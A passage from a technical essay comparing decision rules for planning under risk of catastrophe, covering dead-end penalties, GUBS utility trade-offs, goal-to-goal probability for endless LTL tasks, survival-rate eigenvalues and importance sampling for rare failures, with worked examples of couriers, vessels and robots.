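The two-stage method is slow because it must check that its estimate of the highest chance of success is correct, which can require examining every state the planner could reach. The check is slowest when some policy is certain to succeed. The finite-penalty method is fast mainly because the program uses rules of thumb to recognise most dead ends and assign them the penalty D at once. When Kolobov and colleagues turned these rules off, the running time rose by orders of magnitude.

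These results are good evidence that a large finite penalty can save time, but not that 500 is a safe choice for other problems. The researchers chose 500 after examining each problem, and they knew it was high enough because they had also solved the problems by the slow method.

### How cost alone can favour a plan that nearly always fails

Ordinary cost minimisation can go badly wrong even when the expected costs are finite. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, independently proposed the same rule of goal probability first and cost second, with an example of four policies:

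- Policies 1 and 2 start with a step that costs 1 and 2 respectively. The step leads to the goal 90% of the time and to a halfway point otherwise.
- Policy 3 starts with a step that costs −1, which means that it pays the traveller 1. It leads to the halfway point 10% of the time and to a dead end otherwise.
- Policy 4 is to stay at the start forever.

From the halfway point, another step costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. Staying at the dead end costs nothing.

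| Policy | Chance of success | Expected cost, all runs | Expected cost, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 95% | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 5% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | infinite | none succeed |

(The paper prints 1.85 for the second policy's cost in successful runs, but its own sum, 1.95/0.95, is 2.05.)

Minimising expected cost over all runs selects policy 3, which fails 95% of the time, because failed runs end quickly and the first step earns a reward. Policy 3 also has the lowest cost among successful runs, so considering only those runs doesn't change the choice. Maximising the chance of success first leaves policies 1 and 2, and policy 1 has the lower cost of the two. Adding a penalty for failure would also select policy 1 in this case if the penalty were above about 2.2, where policies 1 and 3 tie.

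If each step spent at the dead end cost 1 instead of 0, the expected cost over all runs would be infinite for every policy. The chances of success and the costs of successful runs would not change, so the two-stage rule would still select policy 1.

Policy 4 shows why it isn't enough for a planner to check that each action preserves the traveller's best chance of success. Waiting for one step preserves it, because she can still take policy 1 afterwards, so the planner might wait forever. Teichteil-Königsbuch shows that the second stage prevents this if every step before the goal has a positive cost, because waiting forever then has infinite total cost.

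Discounting future costs makes their total finite, but minimising that total doesn't always give the best chance of success. Teichteil-Königsbuch shows this with a simulated grid in which a robot reaches its goal through one of two pairs of doors. Each door may close permanently with probability 0.25. One pair offers a more direct and less risky route, but if a door there closes, every later move costs an extra 3, compared with an extra 1 at the other pair. Programs that minimised discounted cost did not find the policy with the best chance of success, because they also worked to reduce the cost of failure.

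In a second version, both routes had the same chance of success. The discounting programs then chose the route that cost more when the robot succeeded, again because it cost less when the robot failed. This may be reasonable if a trapped robot really uses more fuel for years, since its owner has a reason to care about that, but it is a mistake if the extra costs exist only in the model.

### A tiny gain in safety at any cost

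If the chance of success comes strictly first, no saving, however large, can justify even a slightly lower chance. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) illustrates this with a man who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. He can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge or start swimming at any point before it. Each stroke succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the current carries him downstream. The swim becomes safer the further he walks, but only the bridge is completely safe.

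Suppose the river is three strokes wide and each failed stroke carries him 1 metre downstream. If he enters 10 metres above the waterfall, he drowns only if he fails ten times before he succeeds three times, which has a probability of about 1 in 220,000. The two-stage rule still requires him to walk nearly 10 kilometres further to remove that risk, and it would require him to walk to the bridge even if it were 1,000 kilometres away.

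Freire and Delgado prove that for any extra cost, however large, and any gain in the chance of success, however small, there is a problem in which following the rule means accepting that cost for that gain. The rule therefore represents the preferences of someone who would never give up any safety for anything else. People who cross roads to save a few minutes don't have such preferences, even if they say that their lives are priceless.

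Wellman and Doyle raised this objection in 1991, arguing in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals alone are not a sufficient basis for choosing actions. Haddawy and Hanks (1998) similarly warned in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* that strict goal satisfaction may be too restrictive a measure of good behaviour. Otsubo's limit on the probability of failure is one way to relax the rule.

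### Failures that aren't catastrophes

The rule can also lead to reckless choices, because it counts every failure to reach the goal as equally bad. Suppose a party near the summit of Everest meets a storm. If the climbers press on, they have a 30% chance of reaching the summit and a 70% chance of dying. If they turn back, they all survive but can't try again. Turning back is a dead end in the technical sense because it leaves no chance of reaching the summit, so under the rule they should press on.

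Kolobov and colleagues describe maximising the chance of reaching the summit as minimising the chance of a lethal accident. The two are the same only if every climber who fails to reach the summit dies. A single finite penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the capped equation assigns the same penalty D to giving up as to a fatal fall. The climbers could assign a separate penalty to each outcome. If the penalty is 10 for turning back and 1,000 for death, pressing on has an expected penalty of 700, so they should turn back.

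### What failed runs cost

Ignoring the cost of unsuccessful runs can also lead to a poor choice between plans with the same chance of success. Suppose two plans for delivering a parcel both succeed 95% of the time:

| | Days if it succeeds | Days before it fails | Average, successful runs | Average, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.55 |
| Plan B | 9 | 300 | 9 | 23.55 |

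The two-stage rule selects plan B because that plan saves a day when it succeeds. But one in twenty couriers who follow the rule wastes 300 days.

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, therefore still put the probability of reaching the goal first but change how the planner calculates cost. They include the costs of failed runs, but only until the goal becomes unreachable, which keeps the total finite. This gives the averages in the last column, so the planner chooses plan A. They also report solving problems up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

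Their rule fits cases where failure wastes time or money but does no further harm. It is less suitable when the dead end is a death. If two plans differ only in when the courier dies, it ranks the one in which he dies sooner higher, because he spends fewer days on the road. The original rule ranks them equally. A planner who wants to delay a catastrophe must change the model to make an early death worse than a late one. Trevizan and colleagues also keep the strict order, so someone following their rule would still walk to the bridge.

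### Trading cost against the chance of success

Freire and Delgado's alternative is to score each run by its cost and its outcome together, then choose the policy with the highest expected score. They call this GUBS, for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". The score of a run is

u(total cost) + K, if the run reaches the goal
u(total cost), if it doesn't

The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum. If K is larger than the difference between the two, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, whatever their costs. The planner still does not always choose the policy with the best chance of success, because it compares average scores over many possible runs.

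Suppose u lies between 0 and 1. A safer policy with success probability P scores at least K × P, even if its costs are enormous. A riskier one with probability P′ scores at most P′ × (1 + K), which it would reach if success cost nothing. The riskier policy can therefore win only if

P′/P > K/(1 + K)

K limits how much of her best available chance of success the planner will give up, however large the saving. She never gives up more than half of that chance if K is 1, or more than one-ninetieth of it if K is 89.

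Freire and Delgado apply this to two policies, one that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 and one that succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. The two-stage rule always chooses the first. GUBS is guaranteed to do the same when K is above 89, but may choose the second when K is lower. For example, if u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the choice switches from the second policy to the first as K rises past about 80.

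If failure instead carries a fixed penalty D, and the planner incurs the full cost whether or not she succeeds, D has to be above 99,900 before she prefers the 90% policy. If that policy cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, D would have to be about ten times higher, but a K above 89 would still be enough. Freire and Delgado show that no single D can guarantee the best chance of success in every problem. No single K can either, but K does guarantee that the planner's chance of success is at least a known fraction of the best one.

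Whether that guarantee is desirable depends on the goal. With K above the range of u, the concert-goer would rather spend a million coins and reach the concert than stay at home for free. She can choose a smaller K, but then some cheap failures score higher than some expensive successes. Wellman and Doyle had earlier made a weaker assumption, that success is better than failure at the same cost.

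### How past costs change the plan

Under GUBS, the best action can depend on how much the planner has already spent. Suppose a courier can take a sure route that costs 30 coins or a risky one that costs 5 and succeeds 95% of the time. Let K be 1 and u(C) be e^(−0.1C). A failed run counts as infinitely expensive, so it scores zero. At the start, the risky route scores 0.95 × (0.607 + 1) = 1.53 and the sure one scores 0.050 + 1 = 1.05, so he takes the risky route. If he has already spent 24 coins, the risky route scores 1.002 and the sure one 1.005, so he takes the sure route.

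Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, prove that whenever u is exponential like this, the best policy gives the chance of success strict priority over limiting spending once the total spent passes a certain threshold. By then u is nearly flat, so further spending hardly lowers the score.

This may suit someone who thinks a journey that has already cost so much had better succeed. But many people worry more about each extra coin as their money runs out. A different u could delay the change, but any decreasing function with a lower bound must eventually flatten out.

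The exponential function is also risk-seeking about cost, as Freire and colleagues recognise, although Freire and Delgado had earlier called it risk-averse. An even chance of a cost of 0 or 20 scores 0.57 on average, while a certain cost of 10 scores 0.37. A planner that uses this function can therefore be risk-averse about reaching the goal and still prefer a gamble on cost.

This may explain why GUBS did worse than other methods in one of Freire and Delgado's tests. They simulated a narrower river, with a bridge about 100 squares upstream, at three current strengths. With K set to 1, the swimmer reached the other side more than 96% of the time in all three, well above the guaranteed 50%. In the two weaker currents, GUBS offered about the same trade-offs between cost and the chance of success as a penalty for failure or a discount factor. In the strongest, it gave a lower chance of success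 for the same average cost, though making u less steep reduced the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GUBS, which maximises expected utility rather than minimising average cost.

Keeping track of past spending also makes the calculation larger. If costs are whole numbers, the exact method by Freire and colleagues covers every combination of state and amount spent up to the threshold, much as the fixed-target method for CVaR tracks running totals. They therefore propose approximate strategies that save memory with a small loss in performance. Crispino (2023), in *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm*, found that selective search can do better when the problem is very large or good estimates can guide it. Otherwise, the simpler method may be preferable.

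### Success that depends on the model

All these methods rely on the probabilities in a model, and the model may leave out some dangers. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, describe a drone that can fly close to some trees or take a longer path around them. In a model without gusts of wind, both paths are certain to reach the target, so every rule described here chooses the shorter one, where one gust could cause a crash.

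Grover and colleagues instead ask how many disturbances it would take to push a policy's chance of success below a required level. They can then choose, from the policies that meet that level, the one that would take the most disturbances to push below it. This favours the longer path without needing a probability for the wind, but the planner must still specify what a gust could do to the drone.

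## Pursuing goals indefinitely when failure is certain in the end

A courier with one parcel can aim for the highest probability of delivering it. Other tasks have no set end. A vessel may have to supply an island for as long as it stays afloat, and a robot may have to patrol two rooms forever. The probability of continuing forever can be zero for every policy, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

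Ehlers and colleagues therefore consider only the probability of reaching the next goal. They choose the policy for which this probability has the highest guaranteed value, both from the start and from every goal reached along the way.

### Describing a task that never ends

Computer scientists describe such tasks with ω-regular specifications. A regular language is a set of finite strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes ω-regular languages as the same idea for infinite strings. Here, the string is a record of what happens at each step, such as "corridor, room A, corridor, room B" and so on forever. The specification defines which records fulfil the task.

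People often write these tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". LTL can express many but not all ω-regular tasks. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) lists some basic types, such as always avoiding a place (safety), eventually reaching it (reachability), and eventually reaching it and staying there (stability). Operators can also be combined, as in "always eventually visit room A", which means that at every point the robot will visit room A again later, and so visits it infinitely often.

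Ehlers and colleagues express the task as a parity automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to what has just happened. Each state has a whole number, called its colour. A run fulfils the task if the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even.

For example, a robot might have to visit rooms A and B infinitely often but room C only finitely often. The colour is 3 whenever the robot enters room C, 2 when it reaches whichever of A and B is due next, and 1 at all other times, including after a crash.

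| Run | Colours that occur infinitely often | Task fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between A and B | 1, 2 | Yes |
| Enters C five times, then alternates between A and B | 1, 2 | Yes |
| Visits A, B and C in turn forever | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| Stays in A | 1 | No |
| Alternates between A and B for a century, then crashes | 1 | No |

This specification sets no deadline for the next visit. Ehlers and colleagues leave deadlines out so that the planner doesn't have to trade safety against speed, and the robot can take as long as it needs to travel safely.

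### Why every policy scores zero

In the main example, a robot moves through a space of 70 by 40 cells. It has eight possible headings, travels two cells per step and can turn by one heading at a time, but each turn fails with probability 0.2. It must visit a region on the left and one on the right infinitely often, and keep visiting three regions in the middle in a fixed order. It must also eventually stop visiting, for good, at least one of two other regions, one at the top and one at the bottom.

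Whatever the policy, the robot has at least a 20% chance of keeping its heading at each step. Thirty-five steps in a straight line always take it into a wall, so its chance of crashing within any 35 steps is at least

0.2^35 ≈ 3.4 × 10^−25

If this were the true risk, the robot would last about 10^26 steps on average. But the bound never shrinks, so a crash is still certain eventually. The results below show that the true risk is far greater.

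*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) calls the probability of satisfying the specification the standard starting point for finding good policies for linear temporal logic (LTL) tasks. In this example, that probability is zero no matter how the robot steers.

### The goal-to-goal probability

Let G be the set of occasions that count as goals under a policy π. The goal-to-goal probability is

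p = the lowest value, over the start and every goal in G, of P(π reaches another goal in G from there)

The planner chooses both π and G to make p as high as possible. (Ehlers and colleagues call p the policy's "risk-averseness probability".) She can't count just anything as a goal, because a robot that kept reaching goals forever would have to fulfil the original task. Three rules ensure this:

- At every moment the policy has a goal colour, which is an even number. A state can count as a goal only if its own colour is even and at least as high.
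- When the robot enters a state with an odd colour, the goal colour must be higher than that colour.
- The goal colour may fall only a limited number of times in any run.

In the patrol example, the goal colour is normally 2. If the robot enters room C, which has colour 3, the goal colour must rise to 4. No state has that colour, so the robot can't reach another goal until the goal colour falls back to 2. The planner can allow this drop only a limited number of times, so to keep reaching goals, the robot can enter room C only a limited number of times.

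The goal colour must eventually stop changing, because there are finitely many colours and a limit on how often it can fall. From then on, every odd colour the robot meets is lower than the goal colour, and each goal has an even colour at least as high as the goal colour. So if the robot keeps reaching goals, the highest colour that occurs infinitely often is even, as the task requires.

Such endless runs may have probability zero. The policy is optimistic because the planner designs it around them anyway, and risk-averse because she refuses to accept a lower p in return for speed.

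The calculation restarts at each goal, so past risks don't reduce the risk allowed later, as they would under a limit on the whole plan. For the vessel, p is 0.999 on the short route, 0.9999 on the long one, and zero if it stays in port, so the planner can't improve her score by doing nothing.

Because each new goal has at least probability p, the chance of reaching n more goals is at least p^n. The expected number of further goals is therefore at least

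p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

### Finding the best policy

Ehlers and colleagues begin with a fixed p and ask whether any policy can achieve it. If only one goal colour matters, the method is as follows:

1. Put every state on a list.
2. Use the goal states on the list as targets, and calculate the best chance of reaching a target from each state.
3. Cross off every state from which that chance is below p.
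4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops shrinking.
5. If the starting state is still on the list, some policy achieves p.

Step 2 is an ordinary problem of reaching a single goal, and standard programs exist for it. Mathematicians call the final list a greatest fixed point because it is the largest list that the procedure leaves unchanged.

For example, a vessel might sail from port A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, arriving safely with probabilities 0.95, 0.92 and 0.80. To test whether p can be 0.9, the program removes port C, because the leg from C to A is too dangerous. It then removes B, which leads only to C, and A, which leads only to B. No ports remain, so p cannot be 0.9. When the program tests 0.8, it removes no ports.

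When several goal colours matter, the program does this for each one, from the highest even number down to zero. It then repeats the whole process, allowing the goal colour to fall one more time in each round, until a round adds no new states. It can combine the solutions into one policy because the only history that matters at a goal is the current goal colour and how many more times it may fall.

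The program finds the highest achievable p by bisection. It might test 0.5 first, then 0.75 if that succeeds or 0.25 if it fails. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests narrow it to less than 0.01. Ehlers and colleagues also describe an exact search, which repeatedly raises p to the lowest probability that passed the last test and stops when no policy does better. This search requires exact arithmetic, which most planning programs don't use.

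The policy can choose which eligible states to count as goals. If it had to count them all, making a task easier could lower p. In one example, the best p is 0.68. Changing one state's colour from odd to even can only make the task easier, but p would drop to 0.64 if that state then had to count as a goal, because the chance of reaching another goal from there is too low.

### When the policy needs memory

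A planner can maximise the probability of fulfilling a parity task with a policy that depends only on the present state, but to maximise p she may also need to take the past into account. Ehlers and colleagues show this with a process that keeps passing through a central state of colour 3, which it may visit only finitely often. Of the four actions available there, a, b and c each lead to a different goal from which the process has to return to the centre, while d leads to a final state of colour 2. Every move can also end in permanent failure.

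| Leg | Chance of reaching the centre | Action taken there | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of completing the leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first goal | 0.6 | a | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| First to second goal | 0.7 | b | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Second to third goal | 0.8 | c | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Third goal to final state | 0.9 | d | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A policy without memory must take the same action whenever it is in the centre. If that action is a, b or c, the process keeps coming back and breaks the rule against visiting the centre infinitely often. The policy must therefore take d on the first visit, which gives p = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A policy with memory can take the four actions in turn, which raises p to 0.54.

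But this example also shows a weakness of the criterion. Only runs that reach the final state can fulfil the task. The policy without memory gets there 36% of the time, while the one with memory must complete all four legs and does so only about 9% of the time (0.54 × 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.54). If the process can stay in the final state forever, a planner who wants to fulfil the task should take action d immediately, although p is lower. She should therefore first maximise the probability of fulfilling the whole task, and maximise p only if that probability is zero for every policy.

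### Two robot experiments

Ehlers and colleagues tested their program on the robot described above and on a second problem, in which two robots have to carry items together from one place to another. Each move has an 8% chance of going in the wrong direction, and the run ends if a robot hits a wall, an obstacle or the other robot. The robots must also keep visiting the top corners of the space, one each, and stay out of the spots where they collect and drop the items.

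| | One robot | Two robots |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model of movement | 22,401 | 12,294 |
| States in the automaton | 15 | 5 |
| Computing time on a laptop | 30 minutes | 146 seconds |
| Goal-to-goal probability p | 0.891 | 0.599 |
| Expected further goals, at least | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Chance of 10 further goals, at least | 31% | 0.6% |

The last two rows are guarantees that follow from the formulas above, so the robots may do better if some legs are safer than the worst one. Ehlers and colleagues published videos of simulated runs, but they didn't report how many goals the robots reached on average or compare their policies with any others. The experiments therefore show that the method can handle problems of this size, but not how much it improves on a simpler way of steering.

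In the simulation, the single robot often circles many times until it has the right position and angle to pass through a gap beside an obstacle. The two robots sometimes drift apart and drop an item, then immediately go back and try again. Neither circling nor dropping an item lowers p in itself, because only a permanent failure stops a robot from reaching its next goal.

### Slow routes and weak links

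The robot's circling is sensible if it has plenty of time, but maximising p puts no limit on how long it can circle. A planner who maximises p would always accept a longer journey if it were slightly safer. If a new route took 100 days and had a loss probability of 0.00009, she would prefer it to the 2-day route with a loss probability of 0.0001. Over 10,000 days, she would expect about 100 deliveries instead of 3,934.

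Because p is a minimum, it also doesn't change when the planner improves any leg except the worst. A patrol whose legs alternate between success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 has the same p as one with 0.6 on every leg. If the 0.6 leg is unavoidable, maximizing p gives her no reason to make the other leg safer.

The program partly corrects this in practice, because step 2 searches for the best chance of reaching a target from each state, even when a lower chance would be enough. So it would choose an action that succeeds 99% of the time over one that succeeds 60% if both led to acceptable goals. But it doesn't account for how good the prospects are from those goals, beyond checking that they meet the required p.

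This can lead to a very poor choice. For example, suppose a vessel has an unavoidable first leg that succeeds 60% of the time, so p can't exceed 0.6. It can then sail to port B with a 95% chance of arriving, or to port C with a 94% chance. Every later leg succeeds 60% of the time from B and 99% of the time from C. Both ports are acceptable, so the program picks B for its higher chance of arrival. After the first leg, the vessel reaches about 2.4 more goals on average, compared with 94 if it had sailed to C.

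The value of p also depends on how the automaton marks goals. An automaton for patrolling two rooms could mark a goal at each room or only after a complete round, since a robot that does either forever visits both rooms infinitely often. If a patrol's two legs succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99, p is 0.6 when each room is a goal and 0.594 when only complete rounds are. If both legs succeed with probability 0.75, the values are 0.75 and about 0.563. The second patrol is therefore better under the first automaton but worse under the second, although the task is the same. For the same reason, the values of 0.891 and 0.599 in the two experiments should not be compared as if they measured the same amount of work.

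### Counting or discounting the goals

An alternative is to maximise the expected number of goals reached before failure. This number is one case of what Saglam and Byl call the mean first passage value, the average total reward collected before a process ends. The reward could instead be distance travelled, or the number of steps minus a thousandth of the energy used.

Discounting makes each goal count for less the later it comes, as a constant hazard does. The next table compares these methods with p on several patrols, using a discount factor of 0.9 per leg. The last column gives the long-run survival rate per leg.

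| Chance of success on each leg | p | Expected goals | Discounted goals | Long-run survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 throughout | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.99 in turn | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 throughout | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 throughout | 0.98 | 49 | 7.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 on the first leg, 0.999 afterwards | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Every method except p distinguishes between the first two patrols. The last patrol shows an advantage of p. It fails 90% of the time before reaching a single goal, but a planner who maximises expected goals would still choose it because the other 10% of runs are very long. A planner who maximises p would choose the patrol with 0.98 throughout, as a risk-averse person might.

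The same methods give these scores for the vessel's routes, with a discount factor of 0.9999 per day:

| Plan | p | Expected deliveries, no time limit | Discounted deliveries | Survival rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, 1 day | 0.999 | 999 | 908 | 0.999 |
| Long route, 2 days | 0.9999 | 9,999 | 3,333 | 0.99995 |
| New route, 100 days | 0.99991 | 11,110 | 99 | 0.9999991 |
| Stay in port | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

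Counting deliveries without a time limit can favor a very slow route. The new route has the highest expected number of deliveries, but the vessel would need about 3,000 years to make them, compared with 55 years on the long route. Discounting solves this problem if the planner can justify the discount factor. Here she should choose the short route if the factor is below about 0.9991 per day and the long route if it is above that, unless it is so close to 1 that she hardly cares about time, in which case the new route is best.

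### The long-run survival rate

The vessel's survival rate is easy to calculate because the hazard on each route is constant. If the hazard depends on the state, the planner makes a table of the probabilities of moving between surviving states under a given policy. She leaves out the catastrophe, so some rows add up to less than 1. The table's largest eigenvalue, usually written λ, is the long-run survival rate, the factor by which the probability of still being in operation eventually shrinks at each step.

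The earlier game with a coin that lands heads 1% of the time makes a small example. Until two heads come in a row, the game is in one of two states:

| | Next state: tail | Next state: head, game continues |
|---|---|---|
| Last toss: tail | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Last toss: head | 0.99 | 0 |

The eigenvalues satisfy λ² − 0.99λ − 0.0099 = 0, and the larger solution is about 0.999901. For this λ, the settled hazard is 1 − λ and the average wait is 1/(1 − λ). Both values agree with the figures given earlier for this game.

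Byl and Tedrake used this method on a simulated rimless wheel with eight spokes, which rolls down a slope. Each spoke lands like a foot, and the wheel fails if it becomes too slow to continue. The slope averages 8 degrees but varies randomly from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The largest eigenvalue is 0.999998446, which corresponds to an average of about 640,000 steps before failure. The next eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the influence of the wheel's initial speed roughly halves with each step. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies the same measures to walking policies that a computer program learned by trial and error, rather than ones designed by hand.

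The survival rate is a convenient single figure if the starting point soon stops affecting the risk of failure, but it can mislead if an early danger matters. Saglam and Byl imagine a traveller who moves at random between European cities and stops on reaching Istanbul. In one version, they make Paris so large that the traveller usually gets stuck there, and the average journey lasts 10,823 days. The average is about 2,100 days for a journey starting in Kiev and one day for a journey starting in Athens, where the only road leads to Istanbul.

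A planner who ranked policies by λ alone would ignore such differences. She would prefer a plan with a 90% chance of failure at the start and a hazard of 0.0001 per step afterwards to one with a constant hazard of 0.0002 per step, even though the first lasts about 1,000 steps on average and the second 5,000. She would also keep the vessel in port, since λ doesn't reflect whether the vessel delivers anything. The survival rate is more useful for a walking machine, because the machine gets closer to its goal with each step it survives.

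### Later methods for tasks that can't succeed forever

Guo and Zavlanos (2017) take both time and danger into account in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*. In their example, a robot must keep moving back and forth between a base and a place that has a 1% chance of containing an obstacle, without ever hitting one. The robot completes each round safely 99% of the time, but it is certain to hit an obstacle eventually, so many planning methods return no solution.

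The method looks for a group of states in which the robot could, with luck, move from goal to goal without breaking a rule. It then minimises the average cost of reaching the next goal plus a penalty d multiplied by the probability of entering a bad state on the way. The same calculation gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the next goal safely, which the planner can raise by increasing d. This problem always has a solution, whereas a fixed limit on the risk might be impossible to meet.

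If the cost is the number of days at sea, the vessel's owner should choose the long route over the short one when d is above about 1,110 days. She should take the 100-day route only if d is above 9.8 million days. This avoids the extreme preference for slow routes, but she has to choose d. The bound also depends on how often the robot is likely to start from each state, so a dangerous leg it rarely uses may have little effect. By contrast, p applies to every goal, however rarely the robot reaches it.

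Guo and Zavlanos also let the robot continue after a violation, by taking the action that brings it back to the task with the least further violation on average. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints*, similarly let the robot revise a task that it can't complete. In their example, it has to keep visiting two bases, but obstacles surround one of them. The planner first tries to achieve the desired probability of success, then to fulfil as much of the task as possible, and finally to make the journey more efficient. These methods only help if the robot can still operate after a violation, such as crossing a forbidden area, and hasn't destroyed itself.

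Researchers have also adapted disturbance counting to endless tasks. Grover and colleagues report that earlier work computed the most resilient strategies for parity tasks with little more computation than solving the ordinary problem, but only in models without chance. Their method allows for chance but covers only reaching a target and avoiding danger. If a strategy can withstand any finite number of disturbances, they measure how often disturbances must occur to defeat it.

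Ehlers and colleagues hoped to explore whether a robot could gradually learn a good policy while operating. More recent programs do learn policies for endless tasks, though they maximise quantities other than p. *DeepLTL* (2024) describes a program that learns to carry out many LTL tasks and receives a reward of 1 whenever it visits a state that marks progress. If a crash is certain, the total reward is the number of such visits before the crash, so it can still distinguish good policies from bad ones.

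*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) instead uses the average reward per step, for tasks that a program must learn in a single unending run. That average can't rank policies if a crash is permanent, because a robot that reaches eight goals before it crashes and one that reaches eight million both average zero over an infinite run.

The average becomes useful again if the vessel can be replaced. It makes 999 deliveries in about 1,000 days on the short route before it sinks, and 9,999 in about 20,000 days on the long one. If the owner could replace it immediately, the short route would give her more deliveries per day. The long route is better only if a replacement takes more than about 1,110 days. This is also the value of the penalty d at which Guo and Zavlanos's method switches between the two routes.

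## Acting when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

Every plan for the vessel so far has relied on knowing the true hazard of each route, but an owner who opens a new route doesn't know its hazard. She can collect evidence by sailing the route, simulating trips or asking someone who knows the waters, but all three are difficult when the danger is rare and the harm is permanent.

### What a clean record proves

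The owner can say with 95% confidence that a route's hazard is below some figure h once a vessel facing that hazard would have at most a 5% chance of completing n trips without loss:

(1 − h)^n ≤ 0.05, which requires n to be about 3/h

Bounding the hazard at 0.001 therefore takes 2,995 trips without a loss, or about eight years at one trip a day. Bounding it at 0.0001 takes 29,956 such trips, or 164 years at one trip every two days. A single sinking raises the first requirement to about 4,740 trips.

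A safe route can fail such a test. If the true hazard is 0.0001, the vessel has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trips, so about one time in four the owner won't be able to show that the hazard is below 0.001.

The chance that the route is safe also depends on what she had reason to believe beforehand, so passing the test doesn't mean that chance is 95%. Suppose she thought the hazard was equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.0001. After 1,000 trips without loss, there is still a 29% chance that the hazard is 0.001, and after 2,995 trips there is about a 6% chance.

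She also cannot plan as if the hazard were the average of the two. At a hazard of 0.00055, the vessel would have only a 0.4% chance of surviving 10,000 trips. Its actual chance is 18%, nearly all of it from the case where the route is the safer kind. When the hazard is constant but unknown, long survival is more likely than it would be at the average hazard.

### Simulating a rare sinking

A computer can simulate millions of trips without losing a ship, but counting the sinkings is still slow. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, give the standard calculation. If p is the probability of the event, a planner who wants an estimate within a fraction ε of p, with at most a chance α of missing by more, has enough runs at

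(1 − p)/(p × ε² × α)

Estimating a probability of 0.0001 to within 10% of its value, with a 5% chance of missing that accuracy, requires 20 million runs according to the formula. The formula is cautious, and about 4 million would usually be enough. With only a few thousand runs, the most likely estimate is zero.

Importance sampling makes a rare event common in a simulation, then corrects for this by giving each occurrence less weight. Suppose a vessel sinks only if it meets a storm, which has a probability of 0.01, and its pump then fails, which also has a probability of 0.01. The owner can simulate trips with both probabilities raised to 0.5. Each simulated sinking then counts as only (0.01/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0004 of a sinking, because the simulation makes that combination of events 2,500 times too common.

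| | Plain counting | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a storm | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the pump fails in a storm | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Share of runs in which the vessel sinks | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each sinking | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Average estimate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Runs needed, by the formula | 20 million | 6,000 |

The saving depends on knowing how the catastrophe can happen. If a fire could also sink the vessel, with a probability of 0.0001 per trip, and the owner left that probability unchanged, 6,000 runs would have a 55% chance of including no fire. In that case, her estimate would be about half the true hazard, and the results would not reveal the error. Lam and Meesena call such methods "double-edged swords" because they can perform very poorly when badly tuned.

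The simulation is also accurate only if the probabilities she puts into it are. Storms are common enough to count, but she can learn how often pumps fail in storms only by being in them. If she assumes the pump is as reliable in a storm as in port, but it actually fails half the time, the true hazard is 0.005, fifty times her estimate.

### Why an optimiser should start from a safe plan

The owner usually wants to choose a plan, not just to measure the risk of one. Lam and Meesena study the problem of finding the decision x that minimises

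f(x) + γ × p(x)

where f is the ordinary expected cost, p is the extreme risk and γ is the weight on that risk, much like the earlier price of a sinking. For both terms to matter, γ has to be roughly 1/p at the best decision. It is therefore enormous when the catastrophe is rare.

A good importance sampler has to suit the decision under study, but the planner doesn't yet know which decision is best. Earlier researchers addressed this by retuning the sampler after every change to the decision. Lam and Meesena show that this isn't enough, because the search can also fail for a reason unrelated to sampling.

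The usual search method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step, it estimates how steeply the objective slopes at the current decision and moves downhill by that slope times a chosen step size. Suppose a builder wants a sea wall that the year's highest wave tops with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Wave heights follow a standard bell curve, measured from their average, so the right answer is about 4.26. He can find it by minimising the wall's height plus 100,000 times the average amount by which waves exceed it. The slope is then

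1 − 100,000 × (probability that a wave tops the wall)

At a height of 0, waves top the wall half the time and the slope is −49,999. At any height well above 4.26, the slope is close to 1.

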